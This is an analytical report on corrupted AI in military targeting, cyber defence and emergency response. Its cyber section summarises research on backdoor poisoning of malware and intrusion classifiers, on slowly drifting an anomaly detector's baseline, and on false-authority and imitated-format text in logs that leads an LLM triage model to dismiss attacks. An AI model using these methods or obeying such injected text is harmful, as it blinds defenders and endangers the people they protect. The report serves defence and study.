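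Another possibility, raised by Just Security, is that Maven took in old DIA classifications without checking them. If so, the software may have picked up an existing error and "laundered it into the strike package" with an appearance of analytical rigour. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, objects to the phrase "human error" because AI systems shape how their users process intelligence and make decisions. Staff who assumed that Maven would flag an outdated entry would also have had less reason to check it themselves. Experiments on human reviewers can test whether people do become less careful in this way.

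Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's British business, has argued that militaries, not the supplier, are responsible for how they use the system, according to *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, an article on a minor AI news site. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was emphasising civilian protection. Mosley's argument is reasonable about who gives the order but less convincing about what causes mistakes, because a supplier helps decide whether the age of an entry appears prominently or several clicks away.

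The strike could have happened without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after planners relied on an outdated map. It is harder to tell whether this school would have been on the target list if planners had been able to process only a tenth as many targets. That would require knowing how the site was nominated, what Maven displayed and how long each reviewer spent on it.

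The inquiry might contain this information. According to members of Congress, CENTCOM received a first version in April 2026 and has not released it. The military never ordered the last stage of its normal damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would have reviewed all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One of CNN's sources complained that there had been no detailed analysis, while a US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the findings would stay unpublished until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had released them.

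### What changed afterwards

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. CENTCOM has added more open-source material and tightened its rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

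These changes should increase $k$, the number of checks in the earlier formula that use fresh evidence. They would probably have helped at Minab, where a public map or a recent satellite picture contradicted the entry. But Maven still can't correct the official database, so a warning may prevent one strike while the false entry remains for the next planner or any other system that copies it. If commanders did bypass warnings in February, more warnings will help only if someone has to resolve them before a strike can go ahead.

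The added open-source material also gives adversaries a new way to interfere, because editing public maps and building websites is much easier than breaking into a classified database. An adversary could label a missile launcher depot as a school on a public map and build a school website with a timetable and photographs. If Maven compared the depot's entry with that material, it would flag a conflict, and an analyst might remove a valid target or spend hours checking it. This deception would prevent strikes more often than cause them, so it is less dangerous to civilians than the error at Minab, but it could still add to analysts' error fatigue.

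### From a stale entry to a planted one

Minab shows that a false record can pass through a modern targeting process and end in a strike, which is important evidence for the later part of the path a poisoned record would have to follow. The error was accidental, but that gave the reviewers no special reason to treat the entry differently, so they would probably have treated a planted one the same way.

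To cause a strike like Minab deliberately, an adversary would have to get a false classification into a classified American database. An insider might do this directly, but an outsider would have to deceive the analysts who write the entries, perhaps with a fabricated source, staged radio traffic or military vehicles parked outside a civilian building. The reporting on Minab doesn't show how hard any of this would be, or that an adversary could have known which entries planners would use on the first day of a war.

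One disaster also can't establish a failure rate. The public knows about Minab because the checks failed there. It doesn't know how many outdated entries staff caught while preparing the other targets, or how many wrongly listed buildings they struck that happened to be empty. The checking process needs improvement if staff caught, say, 33 of 34 wrong entries, but it barely exists if they caught none.

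A planted error might be harder to notice than the one at Minab. Any recent picture of the school, or a glance at its website, would have exposed the DIA's mistake. An adversary who can choose the falsehood would avoid one so easy to disprove. For example, they might make analysts believe that missiles are in the eastern of two identical warehouses when they are in the western one. A new satellite image would match the record and so wouldn't reveal the error. Catching it would require different evidence, such as an intercepted message or observation over several days.

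### Scale and the Lavender reports

Minab involved one wrong record about one building, but a system that classifies people can make many more mistakes. The best-known reports of this concern Lavender, a machine-learning system that Israeli forces used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said Lavender scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000. Staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. In the first weeks of the war, officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

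The Israeli army denies this account. It says that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. No outsider has been able to inspect the system, so the figures below are derived from the officers' claims and can't be treated as measurements.

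If 10% of 37,000 names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Not all of them will have been attacked. Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name would take one person about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At ten minutes per name, it would take one person about three years, or a team of 36 about a month. An army of that size could therefore have checked the names properly, at least those on the list at any one time.

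Accepting a high error rate would also hide poisoning. Suppose an adversary raised the share of wrong names from 10% to 12%, adding 740 people to the list. A check of 300 names would find 36 errors on average instead of 30, and chance alone often produces a difference that large, so the army would see a system performing about as expected. If the system normally made only 50 errors, 740 more would be obvious.

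One of Abraham's sources also said that the team training Lavender used data on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry as examples of militants, although the source did not consider them militants. If so, the system would have learned to associate militants with habits that police officers or civil defence workers share. An enemy agent who deliberately mislabelled the same people would have the same effect on the model.

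### What the law requires of a commander

The main rule is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats this duty as customary law, which binds all states. Another article defines a military target by its status "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a classification that was correct in 2012 does not establish that a target is military in 2026.

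What counts as "feasible" depends on the time, resources and conditions. Satellites can photograph a fixed building on most clear days, so a recent image is a modest requirement, and Just Security describes the use of years-old data at Minab as difficult to reconcile with the rule. A crew with four minutes before a launcher fires can do much less, but it may still be able to compare data from two sensors, and the commander can test the detector long before then.

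The law also presumes, in cases of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is not a military target. Corrupted data can defeat this protection even when everyone follows the law. If a school is labelled "naval facility", a reviewer who relies on the label doesn't know it is a school, so no doubt arises. The duty to verify has to come first, because the presumption only helps once somebody knows what the building is.

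The American reading of the law would probably excuse a commander who relied on a false record planted by an enemy if reasonable checks had failed to expose it, since that reading accepts a reasonable belief held in good faith. But if the commander has been warned that a record is old or that someone may have tampered with a model, relying on either without an independent source is less reasonable.

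Völkerrechtsblog goes further, arguing that the duty to verify should cover the AI system's own accuracy and reliability. This seems right, since a commander who has never tested a detector can't know how much its output adds to the evidence. But the rule would be demanding, and because ordinary tests can't rule out a backdoor, a commander could meet it in good faith and still rely on a poisoned model. The sensible reading is that testing the model reduces the need to verify each target but does not remove it.

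Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure at Minab was. Human Rights Watch (2026) called it a violation of the laws of war and not a "blameless mistake". Just Security agrees that it was more than an ordinary accident, but doubts that a war crimes prosecution would succeed on the facts then known, because war crimes normally require intent and knowledge. It considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, however, argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failure at Minab was so apparent that it would be hard to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk.

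In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission came closer to the Asser Institute's view. Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026) that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and rejected the idea that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. According to Crust News, the mission also concluded that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department did not accept the report as credible.

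Much of this disagreement is about what the commanders knew. According to Just Security, command responsibility would be difficult to establish without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The warnings CNN describes were more general. They concerned old intelligence on potential targets in Iran and may not have mentioned the school. Commanders can't learn from a general warning which of a thousand entries is wrong, but it gives them a reason to check, and there was time to check buildings that had stood in the same place for years.

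## What happens to cyber defence when its AI is corrupted?

A military planner who doubts a record about a building can order a new picture of it. Network defenders have far more to check, and less time to do it because an intruder can move between machines in minutes. Many organisations run a security operations centre, a team that monitors the network around the clock, and these teams rely on AI for much of that work.

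A malware classifier inspects the files on each computer and blocks those that look malicious before they run. Intrusion detectors do a similar job for network traffic. Some learn known attacks from labelled examples, while anomaly detectors learn what is normal on a particular network and flag departures from it. Threat-intelligence feeds bring in outside reports of new attacks, including the internet addresses and file fingerprints that attackers use. Language-model agents have begun to do the first review of the resulting alerts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes an agent that starts from a single alert, searches the organisation's central log store for evidence, and decides whether to escalate the alert. The paper describes the reliability of such agents as largely unexplored.

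A defender's logs are in one respect easier to corrupt than satellite imagery, because every attempted break-in adds some of the attacker's own data to them.

### Two attacks among a million events

Take a network that records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so analysts receive about 1,095 alerts. An adversary then blinds the detector to one family of attacks, which accounts for 2 of the 100 hostile events. Overall recall falls to

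$$\frac{0.95\times 98}{100}=93.1\%$$

| | Clean detector | Blind to one family |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile events caught, of 100 | 95 | 93.1 |
| Alerts for analysts | 1,095 | 1,093 |
| Overall recall | 95% | 93.1% |
| Recall for that family | 95% | 0% |
| Chance that the detector misses both attacks | 0.25% | 100% |

The attacker has gone from almost certain detection to none, while analysts receive only two fewer alerts a day. If the number of hostile events varies randomly around 100, the number caught on a given day will typically differ from its average by about ten. Analysts would need more than three months of counts to distinguish a fall of two from this variation. Even that assumes that they correctly identify every real alert and that attackers don't change their habits in the meantime.

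A better test is to replay known attacks from each family and report recall by family. This would expose this fault at once, but it would not expose a backdoor that depends on a trigger.

### Malware classifiers and shared samples

Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of files to train a malware classifier. They get many of them from services where anybody can submit a file and a pool of antivirus programs labels it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer et al., 2020) describes an attack for someone who can control the files they submit but not the labels. The attacker submits only harmless files, correctly labelled as harmless, that all share the same combination of properties. The classifier learns to treat that combination (the "watermark") as a sign of safety, and the attacker later adds it to malware to evade detection.

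They tested the attack on a public collection of Windows programs with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. The collection describes each file by 2,351 numerical features, and the watermark set eight of them. When the best version of the attack poisoned 6,000 files, or 1% of the training set, a standard tree-based classifier caught less than 3% of the marked malware that a clean model would have caught. With 0.25% poisoned, it still missed more than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. The attack needed a larger watermark against a neural network, which caught about 5% of marked malware when the watermark covered 32 features and under 1% when it covered 128.

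These figures assume an attacker who can set the features freely. A real program has to keep working after the change, so the researchers' tool could alter only 17 features in an arbitrary Windows file. An attacker limited to those features, who could query the model but not look inside it, cut detection of marked malware to about 45% by poisoning 1% of the data. When the attacker had to design the watermark on a different model, detection fell only to about 55%. The results for the weakest simulated attacker, who is probably closest to a real outsider, are much less alarming than the headline figure. This attacker also had just a fifth of the training data and used a stealthier watermark, and lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% of the data poisoned and 40 points with 4%.

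It is unclear how the attack would scale to a commercial product. If a company trains on 100 million files, poisoning 1% would take a million files, which would be much harder to submit unnoticed than 6,000. Souly and colleagues found that for language models, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data. Severi and colleagues varied the share within a training set of fixed size, so we can't tell from their results whether the same is true of this attack.

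The attacker also faces a trade-off between influence and concealment. Poisoned files have to outweigh the unmarked files that resemble them, so a rare combination of properties needs fewer poisoned files, but a defender looking for oddities can spot them more easily. A common combination blends in with genuine software but has less influence on the model.

Screening out odd-looking training examples is a common defence against data poisoning. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) found that this screening stopped every existing attack tested. New attacks designed to look ordinary got through, and adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%.

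### Teaching a detector that an intrusion is normal

An anomaly detector has to keep relearning what is normal as the network changes. *BEBP* (2018) identifies this retraining as the step an attacker can exploit, because organisations guard their original training data closely but have to update their models from new activity. An intruder who increases hostile traffic slowly enough may never set off an alarm.

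A simplified detector shows how this works. Let $B_t$ be the amount of traffic that it expects from a server in week $t$. It raises an alarm if traffic exceeds that amount by more than a margin $m$, and at the end of each week it moves its expectation a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it observed. If the traffic always stays just below the alarm level, then

$$B_{t+1}=(1+\alpha m)\,B_t$$

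With a 10% margin and a detector that fully adopts each week's traffic as the new normal ($\alpha=1$), the expected amount of traffic more than doubles in eight weeks. If the detector moves only a quarter of the way each week, doubling takes about 28 weeks. Slower learning is safer, but it prolongs the false alarms after a legitimate change, such as a new backup system. The defender can reduce the risk by also comparing current traffic with a much older baseline. Real detectors track many quantities, which makes it harder for an intruder to keep all of them within bounds.

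Research on poisoning statistical detectors goes back to at least 2009, according to *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), though intrusion detection has received less attention than other uses of AI. Much of the early work aimed to reduce a model's overall performance. Venkatesan and colleagues (2021) did this to a network intrusion detector by adding mislabelled samples.

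### A backdoored intrusion detector

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues at the defence company Thales planted backdoors in a neural network that classifies flows (*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, 2026). A flow is a summary of one network connection, with features such as its duration, the number of packets and the gaps between them. The trigger was a particular value of one or two of these features, and was meant to make an attack look harmless.

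The table gives the results for "brute force" attacks, which try large numbers of passwords. The repair, described below, disables part of the network and retrains the rest.

| Poisoned share of training data | Poisoned records per million | Marked attacks misclassified | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100 | 100% | 1% |
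| 0.050% | 500 | 100% | 1% |

The paper's headline claim that poisoning 0.001% of the data is enough held for some triggers but not all, as the first row shows. A trigger using a pair of packet-rate features, for example, worked almost every time at the lowest levels tested. The strongest single-feature triggers involved timing. In a test with two poisoned features, the detector's accuracy on clean traffic stayed at about 97%.

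These doses are far smaller than those in the malware experiments. However, Spelter and colleagues edited the records directly, while an outsider would have to create real connections with the right values and get them labelled as harmless. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one type of model.

The researchers could find the trigger afterwards, but they needed trusted data. Clean detectors can also change their answer when a single feature changes, so sensitivity alone doesn't prove tampering. When the researchers examined one poisoned model by itself, the poisoned feature ranked 21st among the suspects. It ranked first after they trained a reference model on a small set of records assumed to be clean and looked for features to which the two models reacted differently.

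To repair a model, the researchers switched off the neurons most involved in the backdoor and fine-tuned the rest on clean data. This nearly eliminated the backdoor at every dose except 0.005%, where about a quarter of marked attacks still got through. A defender who repairs a model this way therefore has to retest it with the suspected trigger.

### False threat reports

False reports could corrupt a defence without altering its detectors. If a feed lists a legitimate supplier's address as hostile, defenders may block that supplier. If it describes a real attack tool as harmless administration software, analysts may ignore the alerts the tool causes. An AI agent that looks up such reports while investigating is exposed to retrieval poisoning, just as an intelligence analyst's AI assistant is.

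Convincing fake threat intelligence has been easy to write for some time. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a literature review, cites a 2021 experiment in which Ranade, Piplai and colleagues showed security professionals fake threat intelligence generated by a language model. The professionals accepted it about as readily as genuine reports. Language models now write much better than they did then.

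The experiment tested whether text looked genuine, but judging that is only part of an analyst's job. An analyst can also check who published a report, whether the file it names exists, and whether the address it lists has ever appeared in the organisation's own logs. These checks work best against false claims about familiar things and are less useful for a supposedly new attack that nobody else has seen, because a real one would probably lack other evidence too. Feeds that copy from one another can also repeat the same source's error.

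### Hostile text in logs and emails

Unlike older detectors, language-model agents are also exposed to prompt injection. Attackers choose many of the words that end up in security logs, such as the web address they request or the username they try. An email to an employee lets them include even more text.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how often this works. They generated artificial logs and gave a language model three tasks: labelling an event as malicious or benign, summarising it, and recommending a response. Each test used 200 logs, and the researchers added hostile text to one field in each of the 120 that recorded an attack. They tried four kinds of hostile text and four levels of defence.

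Blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled benign, and neither did text made to look encoded. Two subtler approaches did much better. One was to claim falsely that the text came from someone in authority, such as a security manager. The other was to imitate the log's format, so that the model treated the attacker's words as the end of the record and an official verdict.

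| Defence | Attacks labelled benign (false authority) | Misleading summaries (imitated format) | Advice to do nothing (false authority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 34% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 11% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 21% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with a fixed set of answers, but the table shows considerable variation around this average. Against false authority, marking the fields alone did better than either of the more elaborate defences, although with 120 attacks per test the smaller differences could be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a fixed set of answers helps less than one might expect because the restriction applies only after the model has read the hostile text.

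The summaries are the most worrying result for a human reader. With no defence, summaries corrupted by the imitated format left the attack out, described it more mildly or concluded that nobody needed to act. They almost never called the event benign outright, so a monitor that searched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

In the earlier network, the detector caught each attack with 95% probability, so analysts had a 0.25% chance of missing both of the day's attacks from one family. If a language model is added between the detector and the analysts, and false authority makes it dismiss 33% of the attacks that reach it, that chance rises to about 13%, even though the detector works as well as before. If the model dismisses 68%, the chance rises to about 48%. These figures assume that the model judges the two alerts independently. The true risk may be higher,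 since text that fools a model once will often fool it again.

The exact percentages will not carry over to current systems. Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o-mini, which was small and old by the time they published, and they used artificial logs, which are tidier than real ones. A simple simulator they built from earlier research predicted that blunt commands would succeed 92% of the time in a task where the real model never obeyed them, which shows how quickly such figures go out of date. Newer models may resist false authority just as well as GPT-4o-mini resisted blunt commands, but attackers may have found another method by then.

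### When the software acts by itself

So far, the main danger has been a missed attack. The opposite failure is a false alarm that leads the defence to block legitimate systems, and an adversary could cause one deliberately. Poisoned training data might make a detector treat a hospital's own software as malware, and a false entry in a feed could get a supplier's address blocked. An attacker can sometimes get the same result without corrupting anything, by sending hostile traffic that appears to come from the supplier.

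With a person in the loop, most false alarms waste a few minutes each. Automatic responses change the cost. In the example network, only 95 of 1,095 alerts are real, so the probability $p$ that an alert is real is about 8.7%. Let $H$ be the harm that blocking a real attack prevents, and $C$ the cost of blocking something legitimate. Automatic blocking is worthwhile on average only if

$$pH>(1-p)\,C \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{C}>\frac{1-p}{p}\approx 10.5$$

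If an attack on the detector raises its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the detector produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, and less than 1% of its alerts are real. For automatic blocking to do more good than harm, a correct block would then have to prevent about 105 times as much harm as a wrong block causes. A person would probably notice that the alerts had multiplied and stop trusting them, but software that blocks whatever the detector flags would keep going and may cut off thousands of legitimate connections before somebody intervenes.

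Accidents show how much damage this can do. In April 2010, a faulty virus definition update led McAfee's antivirus software to mistake an essential Windows file for a virus and quarantine it. Affected computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. No attacker or poisoned model was involved, but the update reached many organisations at once, and the software acted on each computer before anyone there could stop it.

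A defender can limit the damage by capping the number of automatic blocks per hour and requiring a person to approve any action against critical systems. An attacker who can trigger false alarms might use up the cap before starting the real attack. A cap still seems better than unlimited automatic blocking in most organisations, because a missed attack at least leaves the network running while people investigate.

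Language-model agents make automatic response more flexible and harder to predict. Pandey and Bhujang's model could only give advice, so the worst outcome was a misled analyst or a delay. The same hostile text could lead an agent with permission to act to close the alert, restore a blocked account or isolate the wrong machine. Pandey and Bhujang expect such agents to give attackers more opportunities, but did not test any. There is little public evidence about what happens when an agent goes wrong in a working security centre, and the best-known recent case involves a different kind of AI tool.

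### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, a large exchange, using one of the company's own AI tools along the way. The published details support a narrower conclusion than a headline in The Jerusalem Post, which described this as turning Binance's AI "into a weapon".

Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) summarises the exchange's first report on the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets installed a tampered copy of a common software tool while setting up an AI coding assistant. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and, after several interviews, sent a programming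 test containing malware.

On 20 October the attackers used the internal AI tool, together with the computer they had compromised, to reach the working environments of two more wallet engineers. In the process they found a digital pass that let them deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, which gave them access to the service that signs transactions.

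*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the attackers took control of the wallets through the AI tool. According to the article's more precise timeline, which agrees with Radar Digital's, the tool helped the attackers move from one engineer's computer to two others. Nothing in either account suggests that it approved or signed a transfer.

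The accounts also don't explain what the attackers asked the tool to do. They may have tricked it with hidden instructions (prompt injection), or used access that the compromised engineer already had. There is no public evidence of prompt injection, but according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), Binance is withholding some technical details so that other criminals can't use them.

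There is also no sign that a corrupted output misled anybody. The tool may have worked as intended for somebody who appeared to be a Binance engineer. On present evidence, the theft was a misuse of access and should not count as poisoned analysis. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element, and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model".

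Binance's monitoring detected the June infection, and on the night of the theft the exchange noticed abnormal transfers and began to suspend withdrawals. But the attackers had created authorisations that worked outside the normal withdrawal system, and unauthorised transfers continued for almost four hours. Suspending ordinary withdrawals faster and automatically would not have stopped them. But the attackers drained 233 million units of one currency, XRP, from five wallets in the first four minutes, which is too fast for most human review. The case therefore supports automatic limits on large transfers, provided they cover every route by which money can leave.

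Security agents need broad access to do their job. An agent that investigates alerts may have to read logs from every department, and one that responds to them may be able to disable accounts or isolate machines. An intruder who gains control of either kind of agent can use its access directly, without first corrupting any data.

Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and hired outside experts to review its findings, which remain preliminary. *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. Binance will now limit employees to the information their jobs require. The statement suggests the company considers access a problem worth fixing, but it doesn't establish that the looser permissions let the thieves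 in.

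## What happens to emergency response when its AI is corrupted?

A network team that blocks the wrong server can usually restore it within hours, but an ambulance sent to the wrong address may reach the right one too late. Emergency services also have to accept information from anyone who can make a phone call or post a picture, so they can't vet their sources in advance as an intelligence agency can.

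### Live systems and pilots

In Seattle, software from Corti, a Danish company, listens to every medical call to 911, the US emergency number (Beekman, 2026, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*). Since December 2023, it has prompted dispatchers to send some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty. The fire department's medical director has said the next step is to use the system for more serious calls.

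Most other uses in American call centres carry less risk. AI agents answer non-emergency lines in two counties near Seattle, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased rollout of a similar system. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a separate pilot in which Corti's software transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients.

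| Task | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency medical calls | Seattle | Live since December 2023 |
| Answering non-emergency calls | Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle | Live in 2026 |
| Answering non-emergency calls | Westcomm, Massachusetts | Phased rollout, announced August 2026 |
| Notes for ambulance crews | Seattle | Pilot from August 2026 |
| Spotting wildfire smoke on cameras | California | Live since 2023 |
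| River flood forecasts | Google | Live |
| Mapping damage from satellite images | Turkey, after the 2023 earthquakes | Trial use |
| Sorting social media reports | Research tools in several disasters since the 2010s | Trial use |
| Earthquake alerts | ShakeAlert, US West Coast | Live and automatic, though not described as AI |

National figures tend to mix these stages. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure might include centres that have only seen a sales demonstration. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, lists further uses that are possible but not necessarily deployed, such as gunshot detection and the monitoring of sensors and satellites.

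### One false site, five real victims

Corrupted triage can send crews where nobody needs them, or give too low a priority to people who do. Even uncorrupted systems make both errors. Beekman cites Danish research in which Corti's software recognised cardiac arrest in emergency calls faster than dispatchers did, but with more false positives. Ranking somebody too low can be fatal. In 2022 a Seattle retiree, Pamela Hogan, called 911, was transferred to the nurse line and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She was found dead at home, having received no care, and her estate has since sued. The live AI prompts that now steer callers towards the same line did not exist at the time.

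The harm from a false demand is harder to see because it falls on somebody else. Suppose an earthquake has brought down six buildings, where rescue crews arriving in time could save 12, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 2 people respectively. Each crew has time for only one site. A damage-mapping model ranks the sites, and the crews go to the highest-ranked ones. The table shows how many people they save.

| What the model gets wrong | Saved with 4 crews | Saved with 7 crews |
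|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 38 |
| One false site at the top | 28 | 38 |
| Three false sites at the top | 12 | 33 |
| Worst site ranked last | 24 | 38 |
| Worst site missing from the list | 24 | 26 |

With four crews, one false site costs five lives. The crew that should have gone to the fourth building is standing outside an intact one. More generally, let $v_i$ be the number of people a crew could save at the $i$-th worst site, and $K$ the number of crews. If $f$ false sites go to the top of the list, the number of people lost is

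$$\sum_{i=K-f+1}^{K} v_i$$

When spare crews are available, one can go to the first false site without delaying help to a real one. A hoax that is a nuisance on a quiet day can therefore be deadly after an earthquake, when few crews are spare. Spare crews don't help much when the model leaves a real site off the list, because nobody knows to send them there.

In reality, a crew that sees at a glance that a building is standing can move on, so the people at the fourth site may get help late instead of never, as in the example. Survivors and neighbours will also report collapsed buildings that the model missed if they can call, but the phone network may be down in the worst-hit districts.

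An adversary has more reason to poison a model to hide damage than to waste crews' time, since hoax calls are a much easier way to do that. A state that planned to bomb a city might want the city's damage maps to miss certain districts, though this is speculation about motive.

### How easily could someone poison these models?

The public evidence on poisoned emergency models is thin, and the closest experiments concern other tasks. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in models that several parties train together, includes a classifier that labels tweets as positive or negative. The attacker begins some training tweets with a sentence in which the writer mentions being African American, and changes those tweets' labels. A real person might write such a sentence. If a model that sorts crisis messages had a similar backdoor, an ordinary phrase in a victim's own plea for help could cause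 the model to rank the plea as unimportant.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes tests of image poisoning that involve adding a small white square to 5%, 10% or 20% of the eligible training pictures and relabelling them. The pictures come from general image collections, not sets of damaged buildings. Damage mapping is more like the overhead image detection covered earlier, where the results were mixed. None of this gives a usable estimate of how many poisoned examples would corrupt a damage map or a queue of emergency messages.

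Residents' calls are one plausible way to poison Seattle's call system, because Corti has used them to train it. A few hoax calls would probably achieve little, since the attacker would also need the recordings to be mislabelled. Corti says it can't use Seattle's calls to train models for other customers, so a fault introduced this way should stay in Seattle. The transcription pilot is better protected because Corti does not train on data from that app, and crews correct each transcript before a language model processes it, then check the result against what they know.

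A fault in the call system might be hard to detect. The fire department told Beekman it had no figures to share on whether AI improves outcomes for callers. In a 2024 news release from Corti, the department's medical director credited the prompts with a 50% rise in calls sent to the nurse line, and the department corrected this to 32% only in May 2026. If an official figure can stay that inaccurate for two years, a corrupted model that diverted a few per cent more callers could easily go unnoticed.

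The AI could also be biased without any attacker. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned that the AI could treat callers differently by accent, disability or race, and the department began live use without addressing this risk. Experts have called for Seattle to suspend the system until the city completes a public evaluation. That seems reasonable to me. If the evaluation compared the prompts with what crews and hospitals later found, it would also provide a baseline for spotting tampering.

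Disaster models are harder to evaluate because disasters are rare. Hershkovitz warns that a planted fault could stay inactive until a crisis. A damage-mapping model may go months without processing an image of a collapsed building, so its first real test could come when crews are already waiting for the map.

### Three false alarms

Past false alarms give some idea of how far a corrupted output might spread and how long it might last, though none shows any sign of model poisoning.

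| Incident | False input | What corrected it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | A missile drill that a worker took for a real attack | Social media posts, then a correction over the alert systems | 13 minutes, then 38 |
| Nevada, December 2025 | Bad readings from five seismic stations | A cancellation by the US Geological Survey (USGS) | Minutes to an hour, depending on the account |
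| Lancaster, December 2025 | A picture of a damaged bridge, probably made with AI | An inspection of the bridge | About an hour and a half |

Hawaii's emergency agency ran a drill with a recording that included both "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE" and "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), testimony from a Federal Communications Commission official, explains that the worker who sent the false missile alert believed the attack was real, and that no procedure required a second person to approve it. Phone carriers passed the alert on within seconds because the system does not let them question alerts.

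MPR News (2018) reports that the agency told the governor within two minutes that the alert was false. The first official denial on social media came at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. The correction took 38 minutes to go out over the alert systems, a delay that the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* attributes to missing safeguards and protocols. The agency's checklist had no procedure for sending an all-clear. Faster error detection would have saved two minutes at most, while a prepared correction could have saved more than half an hour.

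On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the USGS's automatic earthquake warning system, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five stations. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the readings from three stations, a fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth picked up local noise.

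This looks like a common-source error. Five stations seemed to agree, but three of the false readings came from the same communications problem. Suppose each station has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading in any given minute. The chance that five independent stations all give one is $0.001^5$, or $10^{-15}$. If three share a link that fails equally often, three separate faults are enough, and the chance is $10^{-9}$, a million times higher. The figures are invented, but they show why a rule that counts stations can be much weaker than it looks. Software that counted social media reports would have the same weakness if it didn't detect that they all contained one picture.

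Reports differ on how long the Nevada correction took. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, says the USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, puts the cancellation several minutes after the alert, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen, alert canceled* puts it at roughly an hour. The times may refer to different steps, since deleting a web page is quicker than telling everyone who got the alert. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025), members of Congress say the incident confused both emergency managers and the public.

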